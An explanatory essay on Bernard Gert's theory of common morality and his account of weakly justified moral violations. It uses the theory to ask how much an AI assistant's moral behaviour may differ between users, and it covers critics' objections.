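# Weakly justified violations: can reasonable moral disagreement mark how far AI behaviour may vary between users?

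## What does Gert mean by common morality?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can be personalised to behave differently for different users, and some of the differences users want are moral. One user wants help writing a white lie about a friend's new haircut. Another thinks white lies are wrong and wants the assistant to advise against them whenever the subject comes up. An assistant could plausibly oblige both. But if the first user wanted help tricking an elderly aunt out of her savings, the assistant should refuse, whatever the user's moral opinions. The practical question is when an assistant may oblige two users who want it to treat the same moral matter differently.

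The American philosopher Bernard Gert (1934–2011) held that most moral questions have one right answer but that some do not, because people who know all the facts, reason well and make no exceptions for themselves can still disagree about them. This kind of disagreement might mark how far an AI's behaviour may vary between users. Gert died before today's AI assistants existed, so applying his theory to them goes beyond what he wrote.

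Gert taught at Dartmouth College from 1959 to 2009, longer than anyone else, according to the obituary McGee posted as *In Memoriam--Bernard Gert*. He was a leading scholar of Thomas Hobbes and spent decades on hospital ethics committees. His son told the student newspaper that Gert thought moral theories "were pointless unless they could be applied" (The Dartmouth, *Longest-serving prof. Gert dies at 77 in N.C*, 2012). Gert's first book on the subject, *The Moral Rules*, came out in 1970, and he kept rewriting it for 35 years. The fullest version is *Morality: Its Nature and Justification* (Gert, 1998), which he revised in 2005. *Common Morality: Deciding What to Do* (Gert, 2004) is a shorter account for readers without a background in philosophy.

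Common morality is Gert's name for the moral system that thoughtful people already use, usually without stating it. Gert (1989), in *Morality versus Slogans*, compared the moral philosopher to a grammarian, who writes out the rules that English speakers follow but cannot write out themselves. He did not think he had invented the system, and he invited readers to check his account by seeing whether it yields the judgments they already make. He also argued that the system must be simple enough for teenagers to understand, because adults hold them responsible for what they do. On this view, a theory is wrong if it describes a morality that nobody could grasp without a philosophy class.

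### Harms, rules and ideals

Gert's system rests on a list of five harms: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. *How common morality relates to business and the professions* defines a harm as something that all rational people would avoid unless they had an adequate reason not to. Gert claims that rational people agree on the list, but not that they rank the harms in the same order. One seriously ill person may choose death over severe and permanent pain while another chooses to live with the pain. Gert regards neither as irrational, because both are trying to avoid something bad and they differ over which is worse.

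Ten moral rules follow from the harms. The first five prohibit causing a harm directly:

1. Do not kill. (Gert counts causing permanent loss of consciousness as killing.)
2. Do not cause pain. (Mental pain, such as anxiety, is included.)
3. Do not disable. (Abilities may be physical, mental or volitional.)
4. Do not deprive of freedom. (Taking away resources or opportunities counts.)
5. Do not deprive of pleasure. (So does taking away its sources.)

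Breaking one of the other five usually hurts someone, though not every time, and harm always results when people in general stop following them:

6. Do not deceive. (This covers more than lying.)
7. Keep your promises.
8. Do not cheat.
9. Obey the law.
10. Do your duty.

In the tenth rule, "duty" has its everyday sense of what a person's role, chiefly a job, requires. Philosophers who use the word for anything one morally ought to do will misread the rule. A doctor has a duty to tell patients their diagnosis, but a bystander who happens to know it does not. No job can impose a duty to do what is morally unacceptable, so a getaway driver has no duty to help bank robbers escape, even if they have paid him.

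An act that breaks one of the ten rules is a violation, even if the person had a good reason for it. The rules apply to everyone but have exceptions, and most of Gert's theory concerns how to tell a real exception from an excuse. An act that breaks none of the rules needs no justification.

Besides the moral rules, common morality includes moral ideals, such as preventing death or relieving pain, which it encourages but does not require people to pursue. Gert's reason for the difference is that a person can obey "do not kill" towards everyone at all times, even while asleep, but nobody can relieve everyone's pain or spend every hour relieving pain. So it makes sense to punish people for serious unjustified violations of the rules, but not for failing to act on an ideal, since nearly everyone would then be liable nearly all the time. Acting on an ideal can still sometimes justify breaking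 a rule.

Stratton-Lake (2005), reviewing *Common Morality*, doubted that the division is quite so clean. Many people think that someone who could help with little or no sacrifice, and doesn't, does wrong and doesn't merely fall short of an ideal. Gert has a partial reply in a note to the chapter on business and the professions, where he allows that special circumstances can create duties, for instance when one person is uniquely placed to spare another a serious harm without significant sacrifice. Such a person breaks the tenth rule by not helping. The reply does not cover cases where several people could easily help and none does, and in those cases Stratton-Lake's intuition has some force.

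### The two-step procedure

Gert's procedure for deciding whether a violation is justified has two steps. People first describe the violation using only its morally relevant features. They then compare what would happen if everyone knew that this kind of violation is allowed with what would happen if everyone knew that it is not.

Gert's simplest example is someone who breaks a trivial promise in order to help an injured person. He says everyone finds this acceptable but does not go through the steps, which are easy to fill in. Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend at the cinema. On the way she finds a cyclist who has fallen and broken a leg. Nobody else is nearby, so she stays with him and misses the film. Gert lists ten questions whose answers make up the morally relevant features of an act.

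| Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|
| Which moral rule does the act break? | Keep your promises |
| Which harms does it cause, avoid or prevent? | It costs the friend a pleasant evening and prevents pain and perhaps lasting disability |
| What are the relevant beliefs and desires of the person harmed? | The friend expected company and wanted it |
| Does either party have special duties towards the other? | No |
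| Which goods does anyone gain? | None to speak of |
| Does it prevent a violation of a moral rule? | No, the cyclist simply fell |
| Does it punish a violation of a moral rule? | No |
| Is there a morally better alternative? | No, since nobody else can help |
| Does the person act intentionally, or only knowingly? | Only knowingly: she foresees letting her friend down and does not aim at it |
| Is it an emergency? | Yes |

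The table deliberately leaves out names and whether the woman likes cyclists. Anyone who favours a violation when a friend commits it against a stranger must also favour it when a stranger commits it against a friend, provided the ten answers are the same. If any answer changes, it is a different kind of act. If a paramedic had already been treating the cyclist, for example, the eighth answer would be different and the woman would need to judge her case again.

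The second step compares two imaginary states of affairs. In one, everyone knows that people may break minor social promises to help the injured in an emergency. Friends are occasionally left waiting, but people can rely on promises almost as much as before. In the other, everyone knows that people may not do this, and passers-by leave the injured without help to keep their promises. No impartial rational person would prefer the second, so the violation is justified. Now suppose that the woman had skipped the film because she received a more amusing invitation. If everyone knew that a better offer releases people from their promises, they could rely on promises very little, and that harm would reach far beyond one disappointed friend. The procedure therefore covers more than the effects of the single act, and breaking a promise could be unjustified even if it did no harm on the day.

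In Gert's terms, people publicly allow a kind of violation if they would favour it even if everyone knew that it was allowed. He regards people who break a rule in a way that they would not publicly allow as arrogant, because they claim an exception that they would deny to others. The test resembles Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on maxims one could will to be universal laws, but it is less demanding. On Gert's reading, Kant's version has people imagine everyone actually doing the thing, which rules out harmless habits. Nobody could will that everyone follow the maxim "Never be the first to arrive at a party", because then there would be no parties. But people can easily be willing for everyone to know that arriving late is allowed.

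### Who counts as a judge

The procedure's result depends on who applies it, and Gert stipulates that these people are rational, impartial and fully informed. He uses each of these terms more narrowly than in ordinary speech.

Gert calls an act irrational if it harms, or is likely to harm, the person who does it and there is no adequate reason for it. Every other act is rational. A reason is the prospect that someone, not necessarily the agent, will avoid a harm or gain a good. It is irrational to have an arm cut off to win a 25-cent bet, but rational to have it cut off to stop bone cancer from spreading. According to McMaster University's *Bernard Gert, Common Morality Part II, The Moral Theory*, a set of course notes on the 2004 book, a reason is adequate if a significant number of otherwise rational people believe it is. A selfish or cruel person can easily be rational in this sense, because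 harming other people for one's own benefit is not irrational.

Gert relies on impartiality to constrain such people. An impartial person breaks a moral rule only where she would publicly allow anyone to break it in the same circumstances. This does not require equal concern for everybody. A woman who gives only to a heart charity because her father died of a heart attack has done nothing wrong, since choosing among charities breaks no moral rule.

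Fully informed people know all the relevant facts of the case. Gert often writes "equally informed" instead, since explaining disagreement only requires that neither side's view rests on something the other does not know. The condition excludes many actual disagreements. In *Morality versus Slogans*, first given as a talk in 1988, Gert reported that every moral disagreement he had met in seven years on a hospital ethics committee came down to the facts. Gert (2011), in *The Usefulness of a Comprehensive Systematic Moral Theory*, still named the facts as the main source of moral disagreement, but gave much more weight to the disputes that remain once the facts are agreed. Drawing on decades of committee work, he advised that discussion goes better when everyone accepts that a controversial problem may have more than one acceptable solution.

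To explain why anyone should accept the moral system, Gert restricts rational people to beliefs they all share, such as that everybody can make mistakes and be hurt, and supposes that they want to reach agreement. This "blindfold of justice", as he calls it, excludes religious and scientific beliefs. He argues that people under these conditions would all put forward common morality as the guide for everyone. Judging a particular broken promise, however, requires knowing the facts of the case.

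### A game without a referee

Gert calls morality an informal public system. A system is public if everyone it applies to knows what it prohibits, requires, discourages, encourages and allows, and if it is not irrational for any of them to accept it as a guide and a standard of judgment. Games are the clearest examples, because the players know the rules and it is not irrational to follow them. Unlike players in a game, rational people who are responsible for their actions cannot opt out of morality.

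Gert calls morality "informal" because it has no official or decision procedure that resolves every disagreement. *The Definition of Morality* (2002), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Gert and his son Joshua, compares it to a pick-up basketball game. In professional basketball, a foul is whatever the referee calls a foul. A pick-up game has no referee, so the players must agree about nearly every call to play at all, and when they occasionally disagree, no one has the authority to settle it. Morality likewise presupposes overwhelming agreement about most matters and leaves some disagreements unresolved. Law and politics can supply a single rule where a society needs one, as it does about abortion, but they leave the moral question open.

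Although common morality has no referee to settle disagreements, Gert holds that most moral questions have a unique right answer and some do not, a position he calls "unexciting, but correct". He thinks many philosophers wrongly assume that if informed, impartial, rational people can disagree about some moral matters, they can disagree about all of them. These philosophers therefore hold either that every moral question has a unique right answer or that none has. In *Common morality and computing*, Gert (1999) argued that some ethical issues about computers cannot be resolved, but that whether one may illegally copy software for a friend has a clear answer.

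The same holds for the two requests to the AI assistant. Gert says people widely disagree about deceiving others to avoid hurting their feelings, because they differ over how much trust would suffer if everyone knew that such deception was acceptable. No impartial person would publicly allow tricking an aunt out of her savings for the money. As Gert describes it, common morality always separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, but it sometimes leaves more than one acceptable answer.

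## When is breaking a moral rule weakly justified?

Gert classifies violations of a moral rule by whether fully informed, impartial and rational judges would publicly allow them. A violation is strongly justified if all of the judges would allow it, unjustified if none would, and weakly justified if some would and others would not. When the judges would disagree in this way, common morality leaves more than one acceptable answer.

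The word "weakly" refers only to how far the judges agree. A person may have excellent reasons for a weakly justified violation and feel no doubt about it. The violation may also be serious, since Gert puts some decisions about life and death in this class.

### One rule, three verdicts

In *Morality versus Slogans*, Gert applied the rule "Do not cause pain" to three cases. Someone who hurts another person for fun is not justified, because no rational person would want everyone to know that people may do this. A doctor who hurts a consenting patient to save the patient's life is clearly justified, and every rational person would publicly allow it. Gert thinks this is why informed consent matters so much in medicine, where doctors constantly cause pain, disable people and take away their freedom. But if the doctor goes ahead after the patient has refused the treatment, rational people disagree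 about whether to publicly allow it.

The two medical cases differ only in what the patient wants, which is one of Gert's morally relevant features. The second step of his procedure shows why people disagree about overriding a refusal. If everyone knew that doctors may do this, some patients would survive who would otherwise have died. But everyone would also know that they might one day have to undergo painful treatment they had refused, and some people might avoid hospitals. A judge who fears death above everything may accept these drawbacks, while one who cares more about controlling what happens to her own body may not.

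Gert did not label the three classes in that talk or in *The Usefulness of a Comprehensive Systematic Moral Theory*, where he asked whether all, none or only some equally informed, impartial, rational people would be "willing for everyone to know that the violation is allowed". The labels come from his longer books. Hallgarth's 2003 dissertation, *Bernard Gert's Theory of Moral Rules and American Professional Military Ethics*, takes them from there as "strongly justifiable", "weakly justifiable" and "unjustifiable", and applies the same test of all, some or none. Hallgarth discussed the dissertation with Gert by email.

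Hallgarth also quotes Gert's statement of what Gert calls the moral attitude. Everyone is to obey a moral rule except when "a fully informed, impartial rational person can publicly allow" breaking it, and anyone who breaks it when such a person "cannot" publicly allow this may be punished. If "a person" means "at least one person", a weakly justified violation meets both conditions, since at least one such person can allow it and at least one cannot. Someone who commits such a violation therefore has a justification, but society may still punish them. Hallgarth accepts this result because hardly any law would win the support of every impartial rational person, so a government that could punish only unjustified violations could enforce very little.

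An act can be weakly justified only if it breaks a moral rule, so public controversy alone is not enough. Gert (2010), in *Moral Disagreement Concerning Abortion*, gives contraception and homosexual behaviour between consenting adults as examples. Many people condemn them, but neither breaks any of the ten rules, so Gert holds that they are not moral matters and that the objections to them are religious.

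### Disagreements about facts

People often disagree about a violation because they disagree about what happened or what will happen, such as whether Bill or Tom fired the first shot, or whether a patient will recover. Gert met mostly such disputes on his hospital committee, and he thinks they probably outnumber all other kinds even among disagreements that are never settled. He spends little time on them because they raise no special problem for moral philosophy. Scientists and people planning their own lives disagree about facts too.

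Gert sometimes calls a factual dispute unresolvable when the missing facts cannot be found. Such a dispute does not make a violation weakly justified, because the judges in his definition are fully informed and would know which side was right. Predictions are harder to classify, because two surgeons with the same scans and the same information may still expect different outcomes. Gert treats this too as a factual disagreement, since equally informed forecasters also disagree about matters unrelated to morality.

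Getting the facts right can also narrow a dispute without ending it. Gert grants that impartial people will disagree about legalising physician-assisted suicide, because it spares some patients suffering but leads others to feel pressure to die earlier than they want. But he argues that supporters often overstate how much suffering a new law would prevent, because patients can already refuse treatment that prolongs their lives. Once both sides know this, they may still disagree about the law, but their decision will make much less difference to how much patients suffer than it first seemed.

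### Four sources of unresolvable disagreement

Gert gives four reasons why people may still disagree when they agree on every fact of a case and on its morally relevant features.

Rational people agree on Gert's list of five harms but can rank them differently. Some rankings are plainly irrational, such as preferring death to having a tooth filled, but many are not. Gert argues that even a philosopher who counts only pleasure and pain has no generally accepted way to work out how much pleasure makes up for a given pain, or whether intense pain for a few people is worse than milder pain for many. A single correct ranking is even less plausible once death and loss of freedom are also counted.

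Hallgarth illustrates this with gun control. Even if everyone knew exactly how many lives a stricter law would save, some people would accept a slightly higher risk of being shot in return for the freedom to own a gun, and others would not.

Some disagreements arise because people hold different unverifiable beliefs about how others would behave. The second step of Gert's procedure usually involves a question about an imaginary world, so people who agree that a particular lie about a haircut would do no harm can still disagree about white lies in general. Optimists about human nature expect trust to survive if everybody knew that such lies were acceptable, while pessimists expect it to suffer. Gert suspects that optimists also tend to value freedom more highly, so this source of disagreement often appears together with different rankings of harms.

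Such a belief can be hard to tell apart from an ordinary factual claim. In his 1988 talk, Gert discussed whether the "Star Wars" missile defence programme or disarmament was the better protection against nuclear war. He treated this as a disagreement about facts, since both sides wanted to avoid the war. In his later classification, he said that political disputes often involve unverifiable beliefs about human nature, and the dispute over missile defence could easily be an example.

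Experience can also settle a question that evidence once seemed unable to settle. Hallgarth recalls that American military and congressional leaders rejected Brigadier General Billy Mitchell's case for air power, and that the Second World War showed air power's value. A belief that is unverifiable on Gert's definition may therefore become verifiable later. A violation that is weakly justified today could lose that status if the disagreement rested wholly on a prediction that later became testable.

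**Different interpretations of a rule.** People can accept the rule "Do not deceive" and disagree about what counts as deceiving. They may disagree, for example, about whether it is deceptive to say "So pleased to see you" to a guest one would rather not see, or to wear a wig, colour one's hair or put on make-up. The disagreement matters because only a violation needs a justification. If colouring one's hair is deception, wanting to look younger does not justify it, and neither does simply feeling like it.

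The same question arises when a competent patient who depends on a ventilator asks the doctors to switch it off. The doctors need a justification for breaking the first moral rule if switching it off counts as killing, but not if it counts as respecting a refusal of treatment. Gert says that a society's conventions often settle such questions. There may be one right answer when the conventions are clear, but none when they are changing or the situation is new. People can also compare the results of everyone publicly adopting each interpretation. If all the judges agree that one interpretation would have better results, people should adopt it.

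In *How common morality relates to business and the professions*, Gert adds that disputes over interpretation arise from the other three sources. For example, people who disagree about whether switching off a ventilator is killing may rank death and loss of freedom differently. These disputes also do not fit neatly into his three classes, because the two sides disagree about whether there is a violation to justify.

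**People disagree about who the rules protect.** Everyone agrees that the rules fully protect moral agents, meaning people who can be held responsible for what they do. Gert also includes former moral agents who are still conscious, such as people with severe dementia. There is less agreement about other beings, such as animals. Some people think dolphins and the higher primates deserve the same protection as human beings. Most think the rules protect animals, but to a lesser degree. Others think the rules do not protect animals at all.

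Which beings a rule protects can differ from rule to rule. Nobody can make a valid promise to a dog, so the rule about promises does not apply to dogs. People argue most about the rule against causing pain. Most think it covers animals but protects them less, so a reason that could not justify hurting a person without her consent might justify hurting an animal in a medical experiment. A vegetarian who thinks animals have full protection will reject that reason. The two sides can disagree without either being ignorant of anything about the animal or making an exception for themselves.

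Extending the protection of the moral rules to more beings always restricts somebody's freedom. A ban on catching dolphins limits everyone, though it affects people who fish for a living most. Gert therefore thinks that a dispute about who the rules protect can also be seen as a conflict between the freedom of moral agents and the welfare of other beings. His best-known example is abortion, a dispute he considers unresolvable because informed, impartial people disagree about whether the rule against killing protects a fetus.

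### The speed-limit case

Gert chose speed limits to show how ranking harms can produce disagreement that more information would not remove. He thinks it is easier to believe in a unique right answer when a moral question has the form "Should I do this?" But a government setting a speed limit has to ask how much freedom to take away, and several answers may be reasonable.

Any speed limit deprives drivers of some freedom, which breaks the fourth moral rule and so requires a justification. Suppose that a government must choose between 100, 110 and 120 km/h. If smoother traffic at 120 led to fewer deaths, everyone would choose 120, since it would be better for both freedom and safety. But Gert says that studies show deaths rise with the limit. To simplify, he ignores injuries and economic costs, and treats slower driving as the only drawback of a lower limit and extra deaths as the only drawback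 of a higher one. The question is then how many deaths a lower limit must prevent to make up for stopping millions of people from driving 10 km/h faster.

Gert imagines four possible findings, in which each increase of 10 km/h causes 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 more deaths a year nationwide. Going from 100 to 120 km/h is two such increases, so it causes twice as many extra deaths. The table's third column, which is not Gert's, illustrates the extra risk to an average person in a country of 50 million.

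| Extra deaths a year for each 10 km/h | Extra deaths a year at 120 instead of 100 | One person's extra yearly risk of death at 120 | Would all the judges agree on a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1 in 2.5 million | No |
| 100 | 200 | 1 in 250,000 | Gert does not say |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 in 25,000 | Gert does not say |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 | Yes, on 100 km/h |

Gert thinks that at 10,000 deaths a step, every equally informed rational person would choose the lowest limit, so the question has a unique right answer again. At ten deaths a step he sees no reason to expect agreement, because some people would accept a tiny extra risk to drive faster and others would not. He also says that everyone would choose 120 only if the faster road were no more dangerous, because some people hold that life is infinitely precious and would not accept any extra deaths.

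Someone could insist on a single answer by adopting a rule for choosing under risk. The philosopher John Rawls recommended the maximin strategy for choosing the basic principles of a society. This strategy picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied to roads, it favours 100 km/h in all four cases, because the worst outcome for anyone is death in an accident. Gert calls the strategy plausible but denies that it is the only plausible one. People who drive across town for a better dinner also accept a very small risk of death for a modest pleasure, and few of us would call them irrational.

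There is no exact number of deaths at which disagreement turns into agreement. Suppose one judge, Anna, would lower a speed limit by 10 km/h to save at least 50 lives a year, and another, Ben, would do so only to save at least 800. If each 10 km/h reduction saves 200 lives a year, Anna chooses 100 km/h and Ben chooses 120. They have read the same studies, and each is willing to live under the limit they recommend. One more death would not change either judge's mind, and nothing in the accident statistics shows that 50 is a better threshold than 800.

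Placing the boundary at the number where the last rational judge concedes would not make it easier to find, because Gert's test of an adequate reason depends on the views of a "significant number" of people, which has no precise meaning. Gert accepts the same vagueness elsewhere. He says that nobody can state exactly how much pain makes it rational to prefer death, although in most cases it is clear whether the choice is rational. Most cases can therefore be clear even when the boundary is vague.

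The same act, even done for the same reasons, can therefore move through all three of Gert's classes as the facts change. A government might lower the speed limit from 120 to 100. If the slower road were also more dangerous, the change would deprive drivers of freedom and kill more of them, and no judge would publicly allow it. If the change prevented 20 deaths a year, some judges would allow it and others would not. If it prevented 20,000, all of them would allow it.

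Gert relies on his own judgment about the last case, writing "I would think" that 10,000 deaths is enough without proving it. He also allows for people who put an infinite value on life, but not for people who would put the freedom to drive fast above any number of deaths. Most readers will probably agree with him about the second group, though the upper limit on reasonable disagreement depends on ruling that group out.

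### Why this is not relativism

In *Morality versus Slogans*, Gert said he was neither a relativist nor a sceptic. His position can look like relativism, since he thinks two people may give opposite answers to a moral question without either being mistaken. A moral relativist holds that an act can be right by the standards of one society or person and wrong by those of another, and that there is no further fact about which standards are correct.

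One difference is that, for Gert, approval does not make an act acceptable. Torturing a person for the enjoyment of sadists would be wrong even in a society where everyone liked to watch. Similarly, if a majority votes to take away a minority's freedom without justification, the vote does not justify it. Voting is a good way to choose between acceptable options, but it cannot make an unacceptable option acceptable. In the speed-limit case, voters may choose between 100 and 120 if each step up causes ten more deaths, but not if it causes 10,000, because a limit of 120 would then be morally unacceptable.

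Gert also thinks that if a moral question has more than one acceptable answer, this is true for everybody. Someone who insists that only 100 km/h is acceptable when ten lives are at stake is mistaken, whatever society he comes from. Gert calls such insistence about abortion moral arrogance, because it requires believing that all opponents are ignorant, biased or irrational. He does not ask anyone to give up an opinion or stop arguing for it. A person who has to make a decision can act on the solution she thinks best while admitting that other people's solutions are acceptable.

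Gert allows a society's customs to settle whether a polite phrase or a wig counts as deception. These customs affect what people can reasonably take an act to mean. If nobody hears "So pleased to see you" as a report of the speaker's feelings, the phrase misleads nobody. This role for custom does not bring back relativism. Gert holds that deception needs a justification whatever the local customs, since nobody can opt out of the moral rules.

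Gert also argues against philosophers who believe that every moral question has a unique right answer. Classical utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, so the answer should follow from the facts. Gert replies that the facts do not include a correct way to weigh pleasures against pains. Rawls reached unanimity by having people choose principles without knowing who they would be in society. Strict followers of Kant reach it by imagining purely rational beings, who have nothing to disagree about because no desires distinguish them from one another. Real people do have things to disagree about, even when they are rational and impartial. Gert found it odd to expect them to agree about every moral question when they cannot agree about who was the best hitter in the history of baseball.

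Gert thought that the opposite view, that no moral question has a right answer, often came from disappointment. People learn a simple principle such as the Golden Rule, discover that it is a bad guide in some cases, and conclude that morality itself has failed. He compared this to giving up on physics because Newton's three laws do not explain everything. Cases such as torture for fun refute the view, but people overlook them because they spend little time discussing questions on which everyone agrees.

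Defenders of unique answers have a stronger reply than the theories Gert criticises. They can say that a right answer may exist even if informed, impartial and rational people would never agree on it, just as a mathematical statement may be true although nobody can prove it. Disagreement between Anna and Ben would then show only that at least one of them has the wrong threshold. Gert cannot refute this with more examples of disagreement, so his case against it depends on his view that morality is a system rational people put forward to protect themselves and one another from harm. If that view is right, no particular number of deaths is the correct threshold.

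## Is the range of acceptable disagreement really limited?

Moral realists hold that moral questions have answers that do not depend on what anybody thinks or would agree to. If this is true of every hard case, one side is always wrong, and Gert has mistaken our ignorance of the right answer for the existence of more than one acceptable answer. Other critics say that he allows too little disagreement, or that nobody could find the boundary he describes.

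### A right answer that nobody has found

Gert's main reply to realists is that the facts do not include a correct ranking of harms. In *Moral Disagreement Concerning Abortion*, Gert reports that Sweden has a policy of not resuscitating newborns who weigh less than 750 grams. One percent of them might develop into normal children, but the money saved can prevent far more harm elsewhere. Someone who thinks the worst-off should come first will object to the policy even if she accepts the one percent figure and the cost. Learning more about newborns or hospital budgets would not tell her how much priority the worst-off deserve.

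Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, admit that nobody can do the necessary calculation. They say their theory only states what makes an act right. Gert answers that this makes the lack of an agreed ranking less embarrassing but does not provide a ranking.

A realist may suspect that Gert has assumed his conclusion. Carson (2001) argued in *Gert on rationality, intrinsic value, and the overridingness of morality* that Gert begs important questions about realism and that his definition of rationality depends on them. The objection has some force because Gert calls people irrational only if they harm themselves without an adequate reason. If there is a fact about how many lives the freedom to drive faster is worth, a person could meet this low standard of rationality and still get it wrong.

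Realists also doubt that disagreement proves much. Tersman (2021), in *Moral Disagreement*, a survey of the debate, calls a disagreement "radical" if it would persist in ideal circumstances, which is close to what Gert means by unresolvable. Realists can trace many apparent examples to factual mistakes, self-interest, prejudice or too little systematic reflection. Tersman also reports Derek Parfit's suggestion that it is too early to give up on agreement, because people have pursued secular moral reasoning for a relatively short time. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, concluded that some of the arguments from disagreement he examined clearly fail and that the others pose challenges realists may well be able to meet.

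These replies work best against someone who infers from actual disagreements that there is no right answer. Gert's speed-limit case is harder to answer, because he stipulates that the judges know everything relevant and are impartial. For Parfit's hope to come true, Anna or Ben would have to discover something, and it is difficult to say what.

Gert's boundary could still hold even if the realists were right. Suppose the correct threshold is 437 deaths a year. Ben, whose threshold is 800, would be mistaken, but he would still be informed, impartial and rational in Gert's sense. A lower limit that he rejects and Anna accepts would still be weakly justified, because the definition depends only on what such people would publicly allow. Gert would have to give up his further claim that neither Ben nor Anna is mistaken, though.

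A more practical challenge is that arguments can favour one side without settling the matter. Triplett (2007), in *Gert on Unresolvable Moral Debates*, agrees that some moral debates have no resolution but thinks Gert gives up too early. He argues that considerations from outside the moral system can support one position on abortion over its rivals, and that a person can reach that conclusion without being arrogant.

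Gert's 2010 paper examines two well-known attempts to settle the abortion question. Don Marquis argued that killing people like us is wrong because it deprives them of their future, and that abortion deprives a normal fetus of the same kind of future. Mary Anne Warren argued that morality protects persons. She listed five traits central to being a person, including consciousness and reasoning, and pointed out that an early fetus has none of them.

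Gert thinks both explain correctly why moral agents want a rule against killing. They do not want to lose their own futures, so they agree to protect one another. That agreement leaves open whom else the rule should protect. Some want to protect beings that will become moral agents and others do not, and Gert regards neither view as irrational.

This reply is effective against Marquis and Warren, who both claimed to have shown that the other side was wrong. It is less effective against Triplett, who claims only that one side has the better arguments. Gert can accept Triplett's claim, since he encourages people to keep arguing about abortion, and two answers may both be acceptable even if one has better support.

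### Who can tell where the boundary is?

Since nobody can consult a panel of fully informed, impartial, rational judges, somebody has to imagine what they would say. The bioethicist John Arras thought Gert relied too much on his own imagination. In *The hedgehog and the Borg* (2009), he complained that Gert kept writing that "everyone agrees" without offering any anthropological evidence.

Arras gives a good counterexample to the claim by Gert and his co-authors that nobody discusses whether doctors may deceive patients into joining an experiment that cannot help them, because everyone knows that they may not. In the summer of 1963, Chester Southam, a professor at a prestigious medical school, and his colleagues injected 22 frail, elderly residents of a Jewish nursing home with live cancer cells to test an idea in immunology. Southam had federal funding and the support of the medical profession,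 and leading journalists ridiculed his critics. Arras thinks the surprise at the time was that the New York State Board of Regents found against him.

Arras expected Gert to say that the moral rules had not changed since 1963, only people's views about which features of a case matter and how much. Arras did not think this would help, because the list of morally relevant features is also part of Gert's moral system. Gert could also say that Southam's supporters were already wrong in 1963. The beliefs and desires of the person harmed are on Gert's list, whether or not doctors at the time paid attention to them. If everyone knew that doctors were allowed to deceive frail patients to inject them with cancer cells, few people would trust a hospital.

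This second reply leaves the boundary in place but makes it harder to find. If most of a profession can misjudge which violations are acceptable, then widespread acceptance of a violation today is not strong evidence that it is acceptable either.

People who disagree about a case may also disagree about whether it has more than one acceptable answer. Marquis and Warren reached opposite conclusions about abortion, but both thought, unlike Gert, that the question had a right answer. Gert calls that attitude arrogant. Wallace (2007), in *Moral reform, moral disagreement, and abortion*, points out that moral arrogance can be hard to tell from moral reform. Reformers often insist that a question has only one acceptable answer while most people around them think otherwise.

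Gert's theory supports some of these reformers. Slaves are moral agents, so the rules fully protect them, and opponents of slavery were right to insist on one answer no matter how many respectable people disagreed. A campaigner for animals cannot use this argument, because Gert thinks a rational person may leave animals out of this protection. If she says that killing them for food is simply wrong, Gert must say that she is treating a question on which rational people may disagree as if it had one right answer. He would have to say this even if everyone came to agree with her, since the opposite opinion would still be rational.

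Such disputes would be easier to settle if people could identify the best-qualified judges. Some philosophers give special weight to disagreements among philosophers, who have the training and time to reflect. But Tersman notes that philosophers disagree about which method of reflection to use and describe the methods vaguely. It is therefore hard to say whether anyone has reflected competently.

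Gert's definitions suggest a test that one person can carry out. Someone who thinks a violation is unjustified can try to build the best case for publicly allowing it. The case must use true facts, make no special exceptions and rank the harms in a way that is not irrational. If she succeeds, the violation is at least weakly justified. If she fails, she has some evidence that it is unjustified, but she may have missed a better case. The test therefore makes it easier to show that a disagreement is acceptable than to show that it is not.

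One of Tersman's examples shows how difficult the test can be. The social psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett found that white people in the American South were more likely than those in the North to approve of violence in response to an insult. They traced this to settlers from herding societies, where a reputation for violent revenge helped protect a man's cattle. John Doris and other philosophers have tentatively suggested that the disagreement would survive ideal conditions.

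A herder with no police to call might be willing for everyone to know that they may hit people who insult them, and might accept the risk of being hit himself. Under Gert's rules, that could be a defence for hitting someone over an insult. The defence is much weaker in a modern city, where the police can deal with thieves and a reputation for violence protects very little. It is unclear whether any defence remains there.

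### Reasons that Gert excludes

Gert's blindfold of justice bars judges from using religious and scientific beliefs when they decide what the moral rules are and whom they protect. Because many thoughtful people form moral opinions on religious grounds, this restriction could exclude disagreements that most of us would call reasonable.

Contraception is the clearest case. A Catholic who thinks it wrong may know all the relevant facts and hold herself to the same standard as everyone else. Gert denies that contraception is a moral matter, so he does not treat her opinion as one of several acceptable answers.

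Arras finds this plausible for contraception but objects to the underlying principle that morality concerns only how people treat others. He describes a housewife who is content to be servile because she thinks herself unworthy of respect. Kantians could say that she has a moral duty to respect herself, and Arras thinks Gert needs to give an argument against that view. Stratton-Lake criticises Gert on other points but sides with him here. He thinks it closer to common sense to call people who harm themselves for no good reason irrational than immoral.

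Even if religious reasons are excluded, the Catholic may avoid contraception and try to persuade other people to do the same, since neither breaks a moral rule. She needs a justification only if she tries to prevent others from using it, because that takes away some of their freedom, and her reasons then cannot depend on her faith.

Carson objected that Gert's rejection of religious morality rests on an assumption he does not adequately defend. Gert's best defence is that morality applies to everybody, including people who have never heard of a particular religion, and that it would be unfair to judge them by rules they could not know. This is a good reason not to impose a religious rule on others, but a weaker reason for telling a believer that her own conviction is not a moral one.

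Gert restricts the reasons people may give for a position, so a position stays acceptable if anyone can defend it without religion. He does not let opponents of abortion appeal to their faith, but he counts their position as acceptable because an atheist could also want the rule against killing to protect fetuses. He thinks no such defence exists for opposition to contraception.

Gert's exclusion of scientific beliefs may allow too much disagreement. He says that no biological discovery could settle whether the moral rules fully protect fetuses. Biology can still show whether an act causes pain. Suppose biologists proved that crabs suffer as much as dogs when boiled alive. A cook could no longer claim that boiling crabs causes no pain, but on Gert's account he could still claim that the rules do not protect them. Many people would think the discovery had made his position unreasonable.

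Gert probably allows too little disagreement about helping other people. His three classes apply only to violations, and he does not usually count a failure to help as one. He makes a narrow exception for people uniquely placed to help, but Arras says he accepted it only after the philosopher Dan Brock and others pressed him.

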